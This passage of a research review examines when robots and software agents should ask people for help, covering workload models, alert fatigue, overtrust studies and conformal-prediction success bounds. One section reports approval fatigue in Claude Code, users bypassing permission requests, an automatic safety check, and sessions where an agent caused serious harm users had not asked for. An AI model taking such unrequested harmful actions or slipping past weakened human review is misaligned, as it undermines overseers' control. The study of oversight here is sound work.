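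$$G = (\theta_{a^-}^T x + \alpha b_{a^-}) - (\theta_{a^*}^T x - \alpha b_{a^*}).$$

$G$ is the largest amount by which the runner-up could prove better, given the robot's uncertainty. The robot asks a question when $G$ exceeds $w$ times the workload it predicts for the person if it asks now, where $w$ is a scaling factor.

Suppose the best action has an estimated success rate of 0.70, give or take 0.10, and the runner-up has 0.55, give or take 0.20. Then $G = 0.75 - 0.60 = 0.15$. With $w = 0.3$, a predicted workload of 0.4 gives a threshold of 0.12, so the robot asks. If the predicted workload is 0.6, the threshold rises to 0.18 and the robot acts alone.

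$G$ describes a worst case, not the expected benefit of an answer. For example, all six actions work on cantaloupe, but a robot that had hardly tried any of them would get a large $G$ and might ask a question whose answer makes no difference.

To build the workload model, Banerjee and colleagues ran an online study with 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who restricted movement on one side of their body to simulate the effects of a stroke, and 89 people without limitations. A simulated robot asked them questions every minute or two while they added numbers, transcribed a video or had nothing else to do. Some questions were multiple choice, while others required participants to draw a box around a food or explain a failed attempt. After each question, participants rated their workload on a modified NASA-TLX. The researchers combined the ratings for mental demand,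 time pressure and effort into a score from 0 to 1, which averaged 0.36 for the 89 people without limitations and 0.40 for the other 17.

A linear model then predicted this score from the person's starting workload and the recent questions. For people without mobility limitations, its typical error was about 0.24, compared with 0.31 for always guessing the average. Including up to five minutes of earlier questions didn't make the predictions more accurate, and the versions used on the real robot included 50 seconds at most. The version for users with mobility limitations included only the current ten seconds. Since the robot also assumed the same starting workload and type of question each time, this version in effect applied the same fixed penalty to every question. Such a model can distinguish easy questions from hard ones, but it can't represent someone getting tired of questions over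 a meal.

The model can also exaggerate differences between groups. In simulations using the model fitted to people without limitations, LinUCB-QG asked about 87% of food items and 67% of its attempts succeeded. With the model fitted to the other 17 participants, it asked about 33% of items and 34% of attempts succeeded. The two groups' average ratings had differed by only 0.04, but when the robot asked about every item, starting from a workload of 0.5, predicted workload fell to 0.23 under one model and rose to the maximum of 1.0 under the other. A robot relying on these models would have fed people with disabilities less efficiently because of a small difference in ratings.

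The test on a real robot arm involved 18 people without mobility limitations and one with multiple sclerosis. Each plate held a slice of banana, a baby carrot and a piece of cantaloupe, and the robot had up to three attempts at each. Participants answered the robot's questions aloud and had no other task.

| Average per plate | Never asks (LinUCB) | Asks selectively (LinUCB-QG) | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
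| Share of attempts that succeeded | 38% | 68% | 87% |
| Items picked up, out of three | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
| Questions | 0 | 1.74 | 3 |
| Change in workload score | −0.02 | +0.21 | +0.39 |

LinUCB-QG mostly asked about the banana, which the robot that never asked had struggled to pick up. Its questions brought an average of 0.30 extra items each, while the additional questions of the robot that always asked brought 0.12 each. The workload per question was about the same (0.13 and 0.14), so by this count LinUCB-QG skipped the less useful questions. Measured by the share of successful attempts, however, the skipped questions were almost as useful. LinUCB-QG's questions raised that share by about 17 percentage points each, and the additional ones raised it by 15. Someone waiting for food may well care about failed attempts, even if the robot eventually picks up the item.

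The participant with multiple sclerosis reported low workload with all three methods. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that answering was simple and that the participant was used to asking for help in daily life. One person's ratings are little evidence, but they show that it is risky to assume every disabled user wants fewer questions.

### Predicting whether help will work

Jiang and colleagues estimate the benefit of help more directly. Their exploration robot predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much progress it would make alone and how much it would make after a person intervened. It learns to make these predictions from the outcomes of recorded missions, mainly from how much new ground the robot covered. The predictions help the network learn useful features, but the robot bases its decision on a separate output that estimates the long-term reward for sending an alert and for carrying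 on. It chooses the action with the higher estimate.

The reward works as follows. The robot gains a point for each time step in which it explores new ground and loses a point for each in which it doesn't. If it sends an alert and the person's help leads to $\Delta$ square metres of new ground, it receives

$$1 + \frac{10}{1+e^{-\Delta}},$$

which is between 6 and 11 points. If the help brings no progress, it loses a point. It also loses a point if nobody helps and it makes progress anyway, since the alert was unnecessary. If nobody helps and it stays stuck, it gains a point because it was right to ask.

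This reward doesn't measure the person's effort. One successful alert outweighs at least six useless ones, and a stuck robot can earn points by alerting someone who doesn't respond. If the supervisor is very busy, that rule could encourage the repeated requests that put people off in Nanavati and colleagues' virtual office.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether an answer is useful to the robot, which most systems that ask for help assume. They replayed 40 simulated situations with and without an intervention, under closely matched conditions, and the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with the intervention. They also compared their policy with a version of LinUCB that used the same reward but no workload model. In simulated missions, both policies explored more area than fixed thresholds did, but LinUCB's gain was about three-quarters of their policy's with expert-like helpers and about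 three-fifths with novice-like helpers.

In the test with people, 20 participants supervised a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, as it explored an outdoor area. They placed waypoints on a map when it needed help, and meanwhile checked whether it had labelled objects correctly. Each participant did three ten-minute sessions in random order. In one, the robot sent no alerts. In another, it sent an alert if it had moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in ten seconds. In the third, it used the learned policy.

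| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | 0 | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| NASA-TLX workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The fixed thresholds produced about eight successful and nine unsuccessful alerts per session. The learned policy produced about seven successful and four unsuccessful ones, so most of the alerts it eliminated were unsuccessful. It also led to more exploration and a lower workload. Both differences were significant, but the differences in trust were not. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people may find fixed alerts easy to understand because these alerts follow visible signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping.

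### The burden of watching a silent robot

Workload was highest when the robot sent no alerts. Participants found it hard to divide their attention between the robot and the object labels, and they reported that alerts reduced the need to keep checking on the robot. A robot that asks fewer questions can therefore be more tiring to supervise if the person has to watch it instead.

Hoque and colleagues' burden formula leaves this out because it counts only interventions. Adding a term $W$ for the time spent watching gives

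$$B = W + C(L+I).$$

Suppose a person spends 20 minutes of each hour watching a robot that never asks for help. If the robot makes six requests that take a minute each, and the person needs only five minutes of checking, the burden falls to 11 minutes. If the person keeps watching as closely as before, it rises to 26. $W$ therefore depends on whether people can rely on the robot to ask when it needs help. If it often makes errors without asking, they have good reason to keep watching, even if the questions it does ask are well timed.

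The Spot study doesn't isolate the effect of watching on workload. The robot also explored less without alerts, so people may have reported more workload partly because the mission was going badly. The published results don't include how well participants checked the labels, so they don't show whether alerts freed people to do better work. Three sessions with different alert policies also can't establish how many alerts minimize workload.

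Supervising a robot also takes skill. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch recorded missions in which a robot explored tunnels and eventually got stuck. Each person could step in once per mission. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than more experienced people, who gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself. Leaving a novice to decide when to step in can therefore take up their attention and still lead to unnecessary interventions.

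Interviews about assistive robots in *Control Without Control* (2026) gave similar results. People described less mental and physical work when a robot adapted to them without explicit instructions. But with one of the two systems, they reported spending more effort monitoring the robot when it didn't behave as they expected.

The feeding study could easily have missed the burden of watching the robot for mistakes. Two of the three ratings in its workload score asked how burdened or rushed people felt "because of the robot querying you", and a robot that never asks can hardly score badly on those. Spending the whole meal watching the fork in case it dropped food would barely have affected the score.

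Some people also want more contact than an unobtrusive robot gives them. In *When Should Robots Intervene?*, Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026) had 32 people collect supplies for a patient in a simulated hospital storeroom, with a robot that offered help instead of asking for it. An insistent version followed people around and prompted them whenever they turned or moved, while a selective version kept its distance and approached only when that seemed useful. People rated the selective robot as less intrusive (1.91 against 2.88 out of 5), but 15 preferred it and 14 preferred the insistent one. Some felt less supported and more isolated with the selective robot. The two versions spoke about equally often (26 and 28 times per session), so counting messages would not have revealed most of the difference in intrusiveness.

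### Letting the person interrupt the robot

A robot can only ask about problems it notices. If it mishears "tea" as "coffee" with high confidence, it will bring coffee without asking. Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction*, gave people a tablet with a single button to press when something went wrong. Pressing the button doesn't identify the problem, so a language model infers what probably failed from the original order and the list of actions so far, then plans again.

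One study tested a robot waiter in a mock restaurant with and without the button. The robot delivered the right items in 43 of 50 trials (86%) with the button, compared with 21 of 38 (55%) without it. Average anxiety about the robot's behaviour fell from 3.1 to 2.2 on a five-point scale, and the rating for unexpected behaviour fell from 3.0 to 2.5.

The button accounts for about 16 of the 31 percentage points of improvement, because only eight of the 43 successes came from someone pressing it. Without those eight, the robot would still have succeeded in 35 of 50 trials, or 70%. The rise from 55% to 70% must have some other cause. The two conditions had different participants, and those in the button condition may have spoken more clearly or ordered items that were easier to recognise. With so few trials, the difference could also be chance.

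Terashima and colleagues suggest that being able to correct the robot reassured people even if they never did so. That is plausible, since the great majority never pressed the correction button. But the robot also made fewer mistakes when the button was available, which gave people less to be anxious about. Only 36 people in each condition answered the questionnaire, out of 91 without the button and 133 with it, and they may have differed from those who didn't.

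Something went wrong in 15 trials, the eight recovered with the button and the seven that still failed. People therefore caught only about half of the problems, even though they stood close to the robot and watched it. Some didn't notice the mistake, and some, especially children, noticed it but didn't press the button. Terashima and colleagues expect people who watch less closely to catch fewer.

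A stop button is easy to add, and it lets a person stop mistakes that the robot is too confident to ask about. But it works only while someone is watching, so it lowers $C$ in the burden formula and raises $W$. In the kitchen, the person could use the button to save the metal bowl if they happened to look up before the microwave started.

### People who preferred the robot that asked more

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, tested a robot called MICoBot that negotiates with a person over who does each step of a household job. It compares the expected time for the robot to do the step, including time lost to failed attempts, with a price for the person's help:

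$$\text{price of help} = \frac{\alpha\, t}{p}.$$

Here $t$ is the time the person would need, $p$ is the estimated chance that they will agree, and $\alpha$ sets how much more a second of human time is worth than a second of robot time. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in LinUCB.) With $\alpha = 2$, a 30-second job and $p = 0.75$, the threshold is 80 seconds, so the robot does the job itself if it expects to take less time than that. If the person sounds reluctant and $p$ falls to 0.5, the threshold rises to 120 seconds.

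Eighteen people each worked with MICoBot and with a robot whose actions were planned by a language model alone, on jobs such as packing a gift box. They sat on a couch and could do their own work between requests. MICoBot made 2.9 requests per trial, and the other robot made 0.9. People did 40% of the steps themselves with MICoBot and 18% with the other robot, yet 14 of the 18 preferred MICoBot.

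People probably preferred MICoBot because it completed 14 of 18 jobs, while the robot directed by a language model completed five. Every job included steps that the robot could not do, such as cutting open a package, and the language model often assigned those steps to the robot anyway. Its robot never completed either of the two longer jobs. These people were choosing between a robot that asked for necessary help and one that usually failed, so their preference doesn't show that people like being asked.

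Negotiation raised the share of MICoBot's requests that people accepted from 55% to 86%. In one exchange, a person wanted the robot to open the package with scissors, but agreed to open it after the robot offered to fetch the scissors. The burden formula counts the time spent on the job but not on the conversation. Because a higher $p$ lowers the calculated burden of the next request, a robot that talks people into helping can appear less burdensome than it is.

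### Measured and chosen costs

These systems disagree about what a question costs, and most of their prices come from their designers.

| System | What it treats as the cost of a question | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB-QG (Banerjee and colleagues) | Predicted workload, times $w$ | People's ratings; designers tune $w$ |
| Learned alerts (Jiang and colleagues) | One point for an alert that brings no progress or was unnecessary | Chosen |
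| MICoBot (Yu and colleagues) | The person's time, adjusted for willingness, times $\alpha$ | A language model estimates time and willingness; designers choose $\alpha$ |
| Stop button (Terashima and colleagues) | None, because the person decides when to step in | – |

Some planners assign a separate penalty to each kind of help. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) presents one called COIL. In its tests, the penalty is 20 for a question about the user's preferences, between 50 and 200 for a demonstration, depending on the teacher, and 80 for having the person do the task. Putting an object where the user doesn't want it carries a penalty of 100, so a question is worth asking if it lowers the chance of a wrong placement by more than 20 percentage points. The designers based these values on intuition and on earlier findings that demonstrations are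 more burdensome than preference questions.

In the later study *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants gave preference questions an average of 3.8 for physical demand on the NASA-TLX, while people who guided a robot's arm by hand in another study gave 31.7. By these ratings, demonstrations are about eight times as physically demanding, which is within COIL's range of 2.5 to 10 times. This only weakly supports COIL's values, because physical demand is one part of the burden and the ratings came from different people.

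The number of questions can also be a poor measure of the burden on the user, because some questions take much longer to answer than others. *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that has to find one particular object, such as a cabinet, among several of the same kind. It first collects candidates, then asks yes-or-no questions to rule some of them out. On one set of tests it asked 2.2 questions per search, compared with 1.2 for an earlier method that asked for descriptions. But the simulated user's answers totalled about four tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 110 for the earlier method, and the robot succeeded in 23.7% of searches, compared with 10.5%.

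In two studies, participants preferred yes-or-no questions to open ones. They also preferred getting the questions together to having them spread over the search, perhaps because they then had to switch context only once.

Even a measured cost leaves the designer with a choice. Banerjee and colleagues score each method as

$$M = v \times \text{success} - (1-v) \times \text{change in workload},$$

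where $v$, between 0 and 1, is the importance of success. With the averages from their test on the real arm, and success counted per attempt, selective asking scores best only if $v$ is between about 0.43 and 0.49. Below that range the robot should never ask, and above it the robot should always ask. If success instead means the share of items picked up, the range is 0.57 to 0.78. The ratings show how much workload the questions added, but not how much workload a piece of banana is worth. Since Banerjee and colleagues describe this weight as the user's own preference, the person being fed could set it.

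## Complacent approval and its effect on success guarantees

Weighing the burden of a question against task success makes sense only if the answer is useful. People who hear from the same robot many times a day may stop paying attention to what it asks. If nearly all its proposals have been fine, approving the next one without looking saves a few seconds and usually does no harm, but it also lets through the occasional bad proposal, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave.

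A bad answer, or no answer, can have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

| Problem | What the person does about the metal bowl | When to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Says yes without looking at the bowl | When busy with something else, after many proposals that were fine |
| Alert fatigue | Dismisses or ignores the question | After many questions, especially repeated or irrelevant ones |
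| Overtrust in the robot | Sees that the bowl is metal but assumes the robot knows better | Whenever the robot seems competent, even at the first question |
| Honest mistake | Looks properly but takes the metal for glazed pottery | Whenever the options are hard to tell apart |

The causes overlap, since someone who trusts the robot too much has little reason to check its proposals. Alert fatigue often appears in the robot's log as an unanswered question. The other three causes all produce an ordinary "yes", so a designer can't tell them apart using the log. The designer would have to test for them, for example by seeing whether people answer more accurately when they have nothing else to do.

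### Evidence from cockpits, clinics and coding tools

Most of the evidence on complacency and alert fatigue comes from people working with software, not robots. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulator while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. Over four 30-minute sessions, the system caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, for some people. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at noticing when it had failed than people with the variable one. When watching for malfunctions was their only job, people noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was.

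These participants became careless when they had another task to do, and people answering a household robot usually have one. People in the feeding study had no other task, so they may have given better answers than the same robot would get at a busy family dinner. Some of the constant systems were unreliable, so people may stop checking even a robot that makes frequent mistakes. However, nothing in the simulator told people when to look, whereas a help request directs the person to the decision, which may weaken the effect.

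Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They link it to automation bias, in which people miss problems that a decision aid doesn't flag and follow its wrong advice. Training and instructions don't prevent this bias, which can affect teams as well as individuals. Telling users in the manual to read every question carefully therefore probably won't be enough, and asking two people to approve may add less protection than it seems to.

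Clinics have much larger records of alert fatigue because their software logs every warning. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. They received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

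Clinicians who got more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, so two more would roughly halve it (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). About a quarter of the typical clinician's reminders repeated one they had already seen for the same patient that year, and each five-percentage-point increase in this share was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no clear difference.

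Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders, and only one did best in its first months and then faded, as would be expected if people simply got used to alerts. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and it probably faded because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But they also cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. It is therefore still unclear whether people in clinics become less responsive to alerts over months, and single-session robot experiments couldn't answer that question for robots either.

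These comparisons are between clinicians, and those who got more reminders may differ in other ways. Clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit a simple account of overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients explains this. Many dismissals are also correct, because a doctor may have information that the software lacks, so a falling acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that answers are becoming less accurate.

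*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerting, of which 30 reported negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. When alarms became too much, staff sometimes ignored ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and in some cases they switched alarms off.

The closest match to a robot's requests for help is a software agent's requests for permission to act. Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That doesn't prove they are careless, because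 a perfectly careful person would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to measure directly how carefully people review requests. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command. The displayed text was fake, so approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

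The first figure is strong evidence that many people approve requests without checking them properly, or can't recognise a dangerous command. The decline is weaker evidence that repeated requests make people less careful, because testers who reach their fiftieth request may be the ones who click fastest, and they might have missed the command at the start too. The testers were working on someone else's code, where a mistake would not harm them, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic published these numbers to support a product change that replaces most requests with an automatic check, so an independent replication would be valuable.

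Some users avoid the questions. In Anthropic's records, 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permission requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests bypassed. If a robot's owner did the same, the help rate would fall to zero, and a designer who looked only at that number might think the robot had improved.

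### Evidence from robots

The best-known robot evidence concerns overtrust. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people to a meeting room, then staged a fire with artificial smoke and alarms. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot's directions during the fire, although half of them had just seen it guide badly. It had taken them into the wrong room and driven in a circle twice before finding the right one, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016). A hidden researcher controlled the robot throughout. During the fire, people followed its directions to an exit at the back of the building instead of leaving by the marked doorway they had come in through.

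Robinette and colleagues then tried more obvious robot failures on small groups. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room that was blocked by furniture and had no visible exit, most people did not leave by the safe route, and some followed the robot towards the room.

However, responding to a fire alarm differs from answering a robot's question about bowls. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner argues that people in emergencies tend to be tense and confused, and to react to a robot without considering how well it performs. Georgia Tech also notes that people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes in simulations without a realistic emergency. The 26 out of 26 result therefore shows how far overtrust can go under pressure, but a kitchen robot should meet more resistance.

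People also defer to robots when they only have to make a judgment. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in unclear images, with advice from a robot. The advice was random, and participants knew it could be wrong, but about two-thirds changed their minds when the robot disagreed, according to UC Merced's *Study* (2024). It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, and a more humanlike appearance increased trust only modestly, so designers can't expect a plainer body to solve the problem.

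In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, people who got ethical advice from a robot during a military exercise often questioned its moral understanding, and none described following the advice blindly. These accounts are a weaker test of complacency, because people who defer to a robot may not notice or admit it. People may also be more sceptical of a robot's moral judgement than of its perception or navigation, and most help requests in a kitchen concern perception or navigation.

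In all of these robot studies, the robot told people what to do or gave its own judgment. A robot that asks for help signals that it is unsure, which ought to encourage people to check. But the children in the treasure-hunting game trusted the robot more when it asked for help than when it guessed, so asking could also make people less watchful. Testing this would require a robot that asks for help and proposes something wrong.

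Everyday success may build overtrust even without an emergency. *The Development of Overtrust* describes how people take their own good experiences as proof that a system is reliable, such as drivers who take their hands off the wheel because nothing has happened so far. A short run of successes is weak evidence of reliability. If a robot's proposals are wrong 2% of the time, more than a third of its users will get 50 correct proposals in a row (0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36), and those users will see the least reason to check the next one.

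### What wrong answers do to the guarantee

Once people can answer wrongly, which Ren and colleagues rule out in their proof for KnowNo, a single-step task succeeds in one of two ways. Either the robot does the right thing alone, or it asks, the right option is in the prediction set and the person picks it. This gives

$$S = R + aU,$$

where $S$ is the task success rate, $R$ is the share of tasks that the robot does rightly alone, $U$ is the share in which it asks and its set holds the right option, and $a$ is the answer accuracy in those tasks. Conformal prediction ensures that $R + U$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$, so

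$$S = (R+U) - (1-a)\,U \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon-(1-a)\,U.$$

The last term is the loss from wrong answers. Lowering $\varepsilon$ improves the first part of the bound but usually also increases $U$.

Suppose the same robot runs 100 tasks at each of two settings. At the lenient setting ($\varepsilon = 0.10$), it completes 61 tasks correctly without asking for help, and in another 29 it asks and includes the right option among those it offers. At the strict setting ($\varepsilon = 0.02$), these counts are 19 and 79.

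| Answer accuracy | Successes, lenient robot | Successes, strict robot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| 95% | 88.6 | 94.1 |
| 90% | 87.1 | 90.1 |
| 85% | 85.7 | 86.2 |
| 80% | 84.2 | 82.2 |

For each percentage point drop in the accuracy of people's answers, the lenient robot completes 0.29 fewer tasks and the strict one 0.79 fewer. If people answered both robots equally accurately, the strict robot would do better at any accuracy above 84%. But the same person may answer 29 questions more carefully than 79. If answers are 95% accurate for the lenient robot and 85% accurate for the strict one, the lenient robot succeeds in about 89 tasks and the strict one in about 86. With the lenient robot still at 95%, the strict robot does worse whenever the answers it gets are less than about 88% accurate.

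How easily accuracy falls that far depends on what people do when they aren't paying attention. Suppose the robot lists its highest-scoring option first, a careless person approves it, and this option is right in 15 of the lenient robot's 29 useful questions. The strict robot asks those 29, plus 42 that the lenient robot got right without asking and eight where the lenient robot's set left out the right option. The first option is then right in 57 of the strict robot's 79 useful questions, or 72%, compared with 52% for the lenient robot.

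The strict setting gives people more reason to stop checking, because they find mistakes less often, but it also makes careless approval right more often. If the person approves a share $c$ of the questions unread and answers the rest correctly, the lenient robot succeeds in $90 - 14c$ tasks and the strict one in $98 - 22c$. If 95% of the person's answers to the lenient robot are correct, the person is approving about 10% of its questions unread. The strict robot falls below the lenient robot's resulting level of success only if the person approves more than about 43% of the strict robot's questions unread. If people instead misread the options in a way unrelated to the robot's ranking, 12% wrong answers are enough to bring the strict robot down to that level.

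When the person approves everything unread, both robots succeed in 76 tasks, the same number as if they had always acted on their top option without asking. A person who missed wrong proposals as often as Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands would get a similar result. If 83% of questions were approved unread, as early in a session, the lenient robot would succeed in about 78 tasks. If 95% were, as late in a session, the strict robot would succeed in about 77, so its 79 useful questions would rescue about one task. Robot questions may well get more attention than requests to run a command, but a high help rate can still take a great deal of someone's time and rescue very few tasks.

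In Ren and colleagues' office kitchen trials, KnowNo and Simple Set planned equally well, but KnowNo asked for help in 67% of tasks and Simple Set in 81%. If 15% of the answers had been wrong, KnowNo's success rate could have fallen by up to roughly 10 percentage points and Simple Set's by up to roughly 12. Planners that perform equally well with a perfect helper can therefore perform differently with a real one, because wrong answers can affect fewer tasks when a planner asks less often.

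Complacent approval reduces success more on longer tasks, because they need more answers and one wrong answer can spoil the whole plan. If a task needs three answers and each is independently right 95% of the time, all three are right in 86% of tasks. At 85% accuracy, this falls to 61%. But carelessness tends to come in spells, for example when the person is on the phone. The errors would then cluster in fewer tasks, so more tasks would succeed than if errors were independent.

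The success formula also leaves out the harm a careless person can cause by approving one of the robot's options when none is right, instead of halting the robot. The task counts as failed either way, but approval leads the robot to carry out a wrong action. Complacent approval can therefore make a robot more dangerous without changing its success rate.

### Getting more careful answers

A careless person can easily say yes to a yes-or-no question, and the robot then carries out its first choice. If the robot instead asks "the plastic bowl or the metal one?", the person at least has to name a bowl. Offering options seems sensible, but the experiments on wording described earlier measured distraction, preference and successful help, not how often people approved something wrong. It improves the result only if it gets people to look, and could otherwise make it worse. Someone who picks between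 two randomly ordered options without looking is right half the time, while approving the strict robot's first choice unread would be right 72% of the time.

Random order also lets the designer estimate how often people choose the first option unread, without asking extra questions. With two options, a careful person should pick whichever comes first about half the time. If someone picks it 90% of the time, they are probably choosing it unread in about 80% of cases, since 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. But random order conflicts with the instruction that KnowNo needs in multi-step tasks, which is to take the highest-ranked acceptable option. The robot could shuffle the list and show each option's rank, though this might again tempt people to approve the highest-ranked one unread.

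The robot could instead ask people for their own answer before showing its guess. In Holbrook and colleagues' study, participants made a judgment before the robot disagreed, and most still deferred to it, so this order doesn't prevent overtrust if the robot then argues for its own view. Accepting the person's first answer would avoid that problem, but people would have to answer open questions, which take more effort.

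A designer can also plant check questions to which the robot already has the answer. It might propose the metal bowl, wait for a reply and then use the plastic one whatever the person says. Anthropic's study shows that such checks can measure how carefully people review proposals, but it didn't test whether they make people more careful. The flight-simulator experiments offer some indirect evidence that they might, because people noticed more failures when the automation's reliability varied than when it stayed constant. An occasional bad proposal might keep people alert, especially if the robot tells them when they have missed one.

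The main drawback is that every check is an extra interruption that does not help with the task. Measuring accuracy this way is also slow. After 100 checks with 88 correct replies, the margin of error is still about six percentage points either way. A robot that asks ten questions a day and uses one of them as a check would need more than three months to complete 100 checks. People who find out that the robot tests them might also get annoyed, or treat a real hazard as another test.

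The case for fewer, more informative requests has more evidence, though most of it comes from health care. Ancker and colleagues report a link between repetition and acceptance in their own data, and they also cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug alerts. The drop is modest, and part of it may have occurred without anyone becoming more attentive, since removing alerts that everyone dismisses lowers the override rate.

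Cutting repeated questions is an obvious first step. In Ancker and colleagues' records, when clinicians dismissed a reminder the first time, they dismissed 88% of its later repeats for the same patient, and when they accepted it the first time, they still dismissed 52% of the repeats. A kitchen robot that asks every morning which mug someone wants should remember the answer and ask again only when something has changed.

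Clinicians interviewed for the 2026 study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* wanted fewer and better alerts. One quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose, but said doctors would appreciate a single alert when all the blood tests were back. Some felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. If a survey of a robot's users finds little fatigue, it may therefore be because they have stopped relying on the robot's questions.

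Anthropic's data fit this pattern, since users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. People may read a plan more carefully because it is rarer and covers more of the work. But they may also reject a safe plan because they want the job done differently, so careful reading may not explain the whole gap. The comparison suggests that a robot should ask once about the whole dinner-table layout instead of once for each plate.

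Giving people more information doesn't always make them scrutinize a robot more. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), people in a simulated emergency chose between following a robot's directions and following a crowd. They were more likely to follow the robot when it explained itself. That helps when the robot is right, but it also makes people more likely to follow wrong directions. A robot's request should therefore give the person facts to check, such as "this bowl looks like metal", and not just reasons to agree.

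An automatic check can remove many harmless questions and catch some careless approvals. In Anthropic's study, the program that replaces most of Claude Code's permission requests blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and let through six that testers had refused. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the automatically checked ones. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap. A similar program could stop a robot from microwaving metal even if a person had approved it, but the robot would have to recognise the metal through a camera, which is harder than reading a command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

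Conformal prediction could also account for human error if the designer calibrated the robot and the person together. In each calibration task, a real person would answer the robot's question, and the task would count as a failure if the right option was missing or the person chose wrongly. The designer would look for a setting at which robot and person together met the target. None of the planners described earlier does this. Joint calibration would take far more of people's time than labelling the right options once, because the questions change with the setting. The guarantee would also hold only while people answered as they did during calibration, and someone who concentrates for an hour in a laboratory may not do so after three months at home.

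A simpler approach is to measure answer accuracy in ordinary use and put a cautious estimate into the formula. If people answer 90 of 100 check questions correctly, the designer can be about 95% confident that their accuracy on such questions is at least 84%. For the strict robot in the example, the designer could then guarantee about 85 successes in 100 tasks, not 98.

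## Records from robots in everyday use

Researchers running an experiment on help requests make sure somebody is there to ask, but a robot at work has to find its own helper. That person may be busy or may not benefit from the robot, and sometimes nobody is around. Records of working robots show how long the search takes and whose time it uses.

Some of the most detailed records come from the CoBots, four wheeled robots that a group at Carnegie Mellon University ran mainly in its own buildings. People booked them on a website to deliver a spoken message, carry an object, escort a visitor or go to a room. A CoBot finds its way alone, but it has no arms, so it can't load a parcel or press a lift button.

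CoBot needs a person at the lift no matter how certain it is of its plan, so a better planner would not remove these requests. The kitchen robots described earlier, by contrast, asked for help because they were unsure which action was right, and a designer could make them ask less by raising the target error level.

### Two weeks of errands

In *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building*, Veloso, Biswas and colleagues (2012) describe two weeks in which CoBot-2 served four floors of an office building for two hours each weekday. More than 100 people registered to use the robot, and it completed 140 tasks, 66 of which involved the lift. For each ride, it asked whoever was there to press the call button, say which lift was coming, hold the door, press the floor button and say when the lift had reached that floor.

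| What the robot was doing | Time | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 6 h 17 min | 68% |
| Waiting for someone to move out of its way | 36 min | 7% |
| Waiting for help with the lift | 1 h 2 min | 11% |
| Waiting for the people it was serving | 1 h 18 min | 14% |

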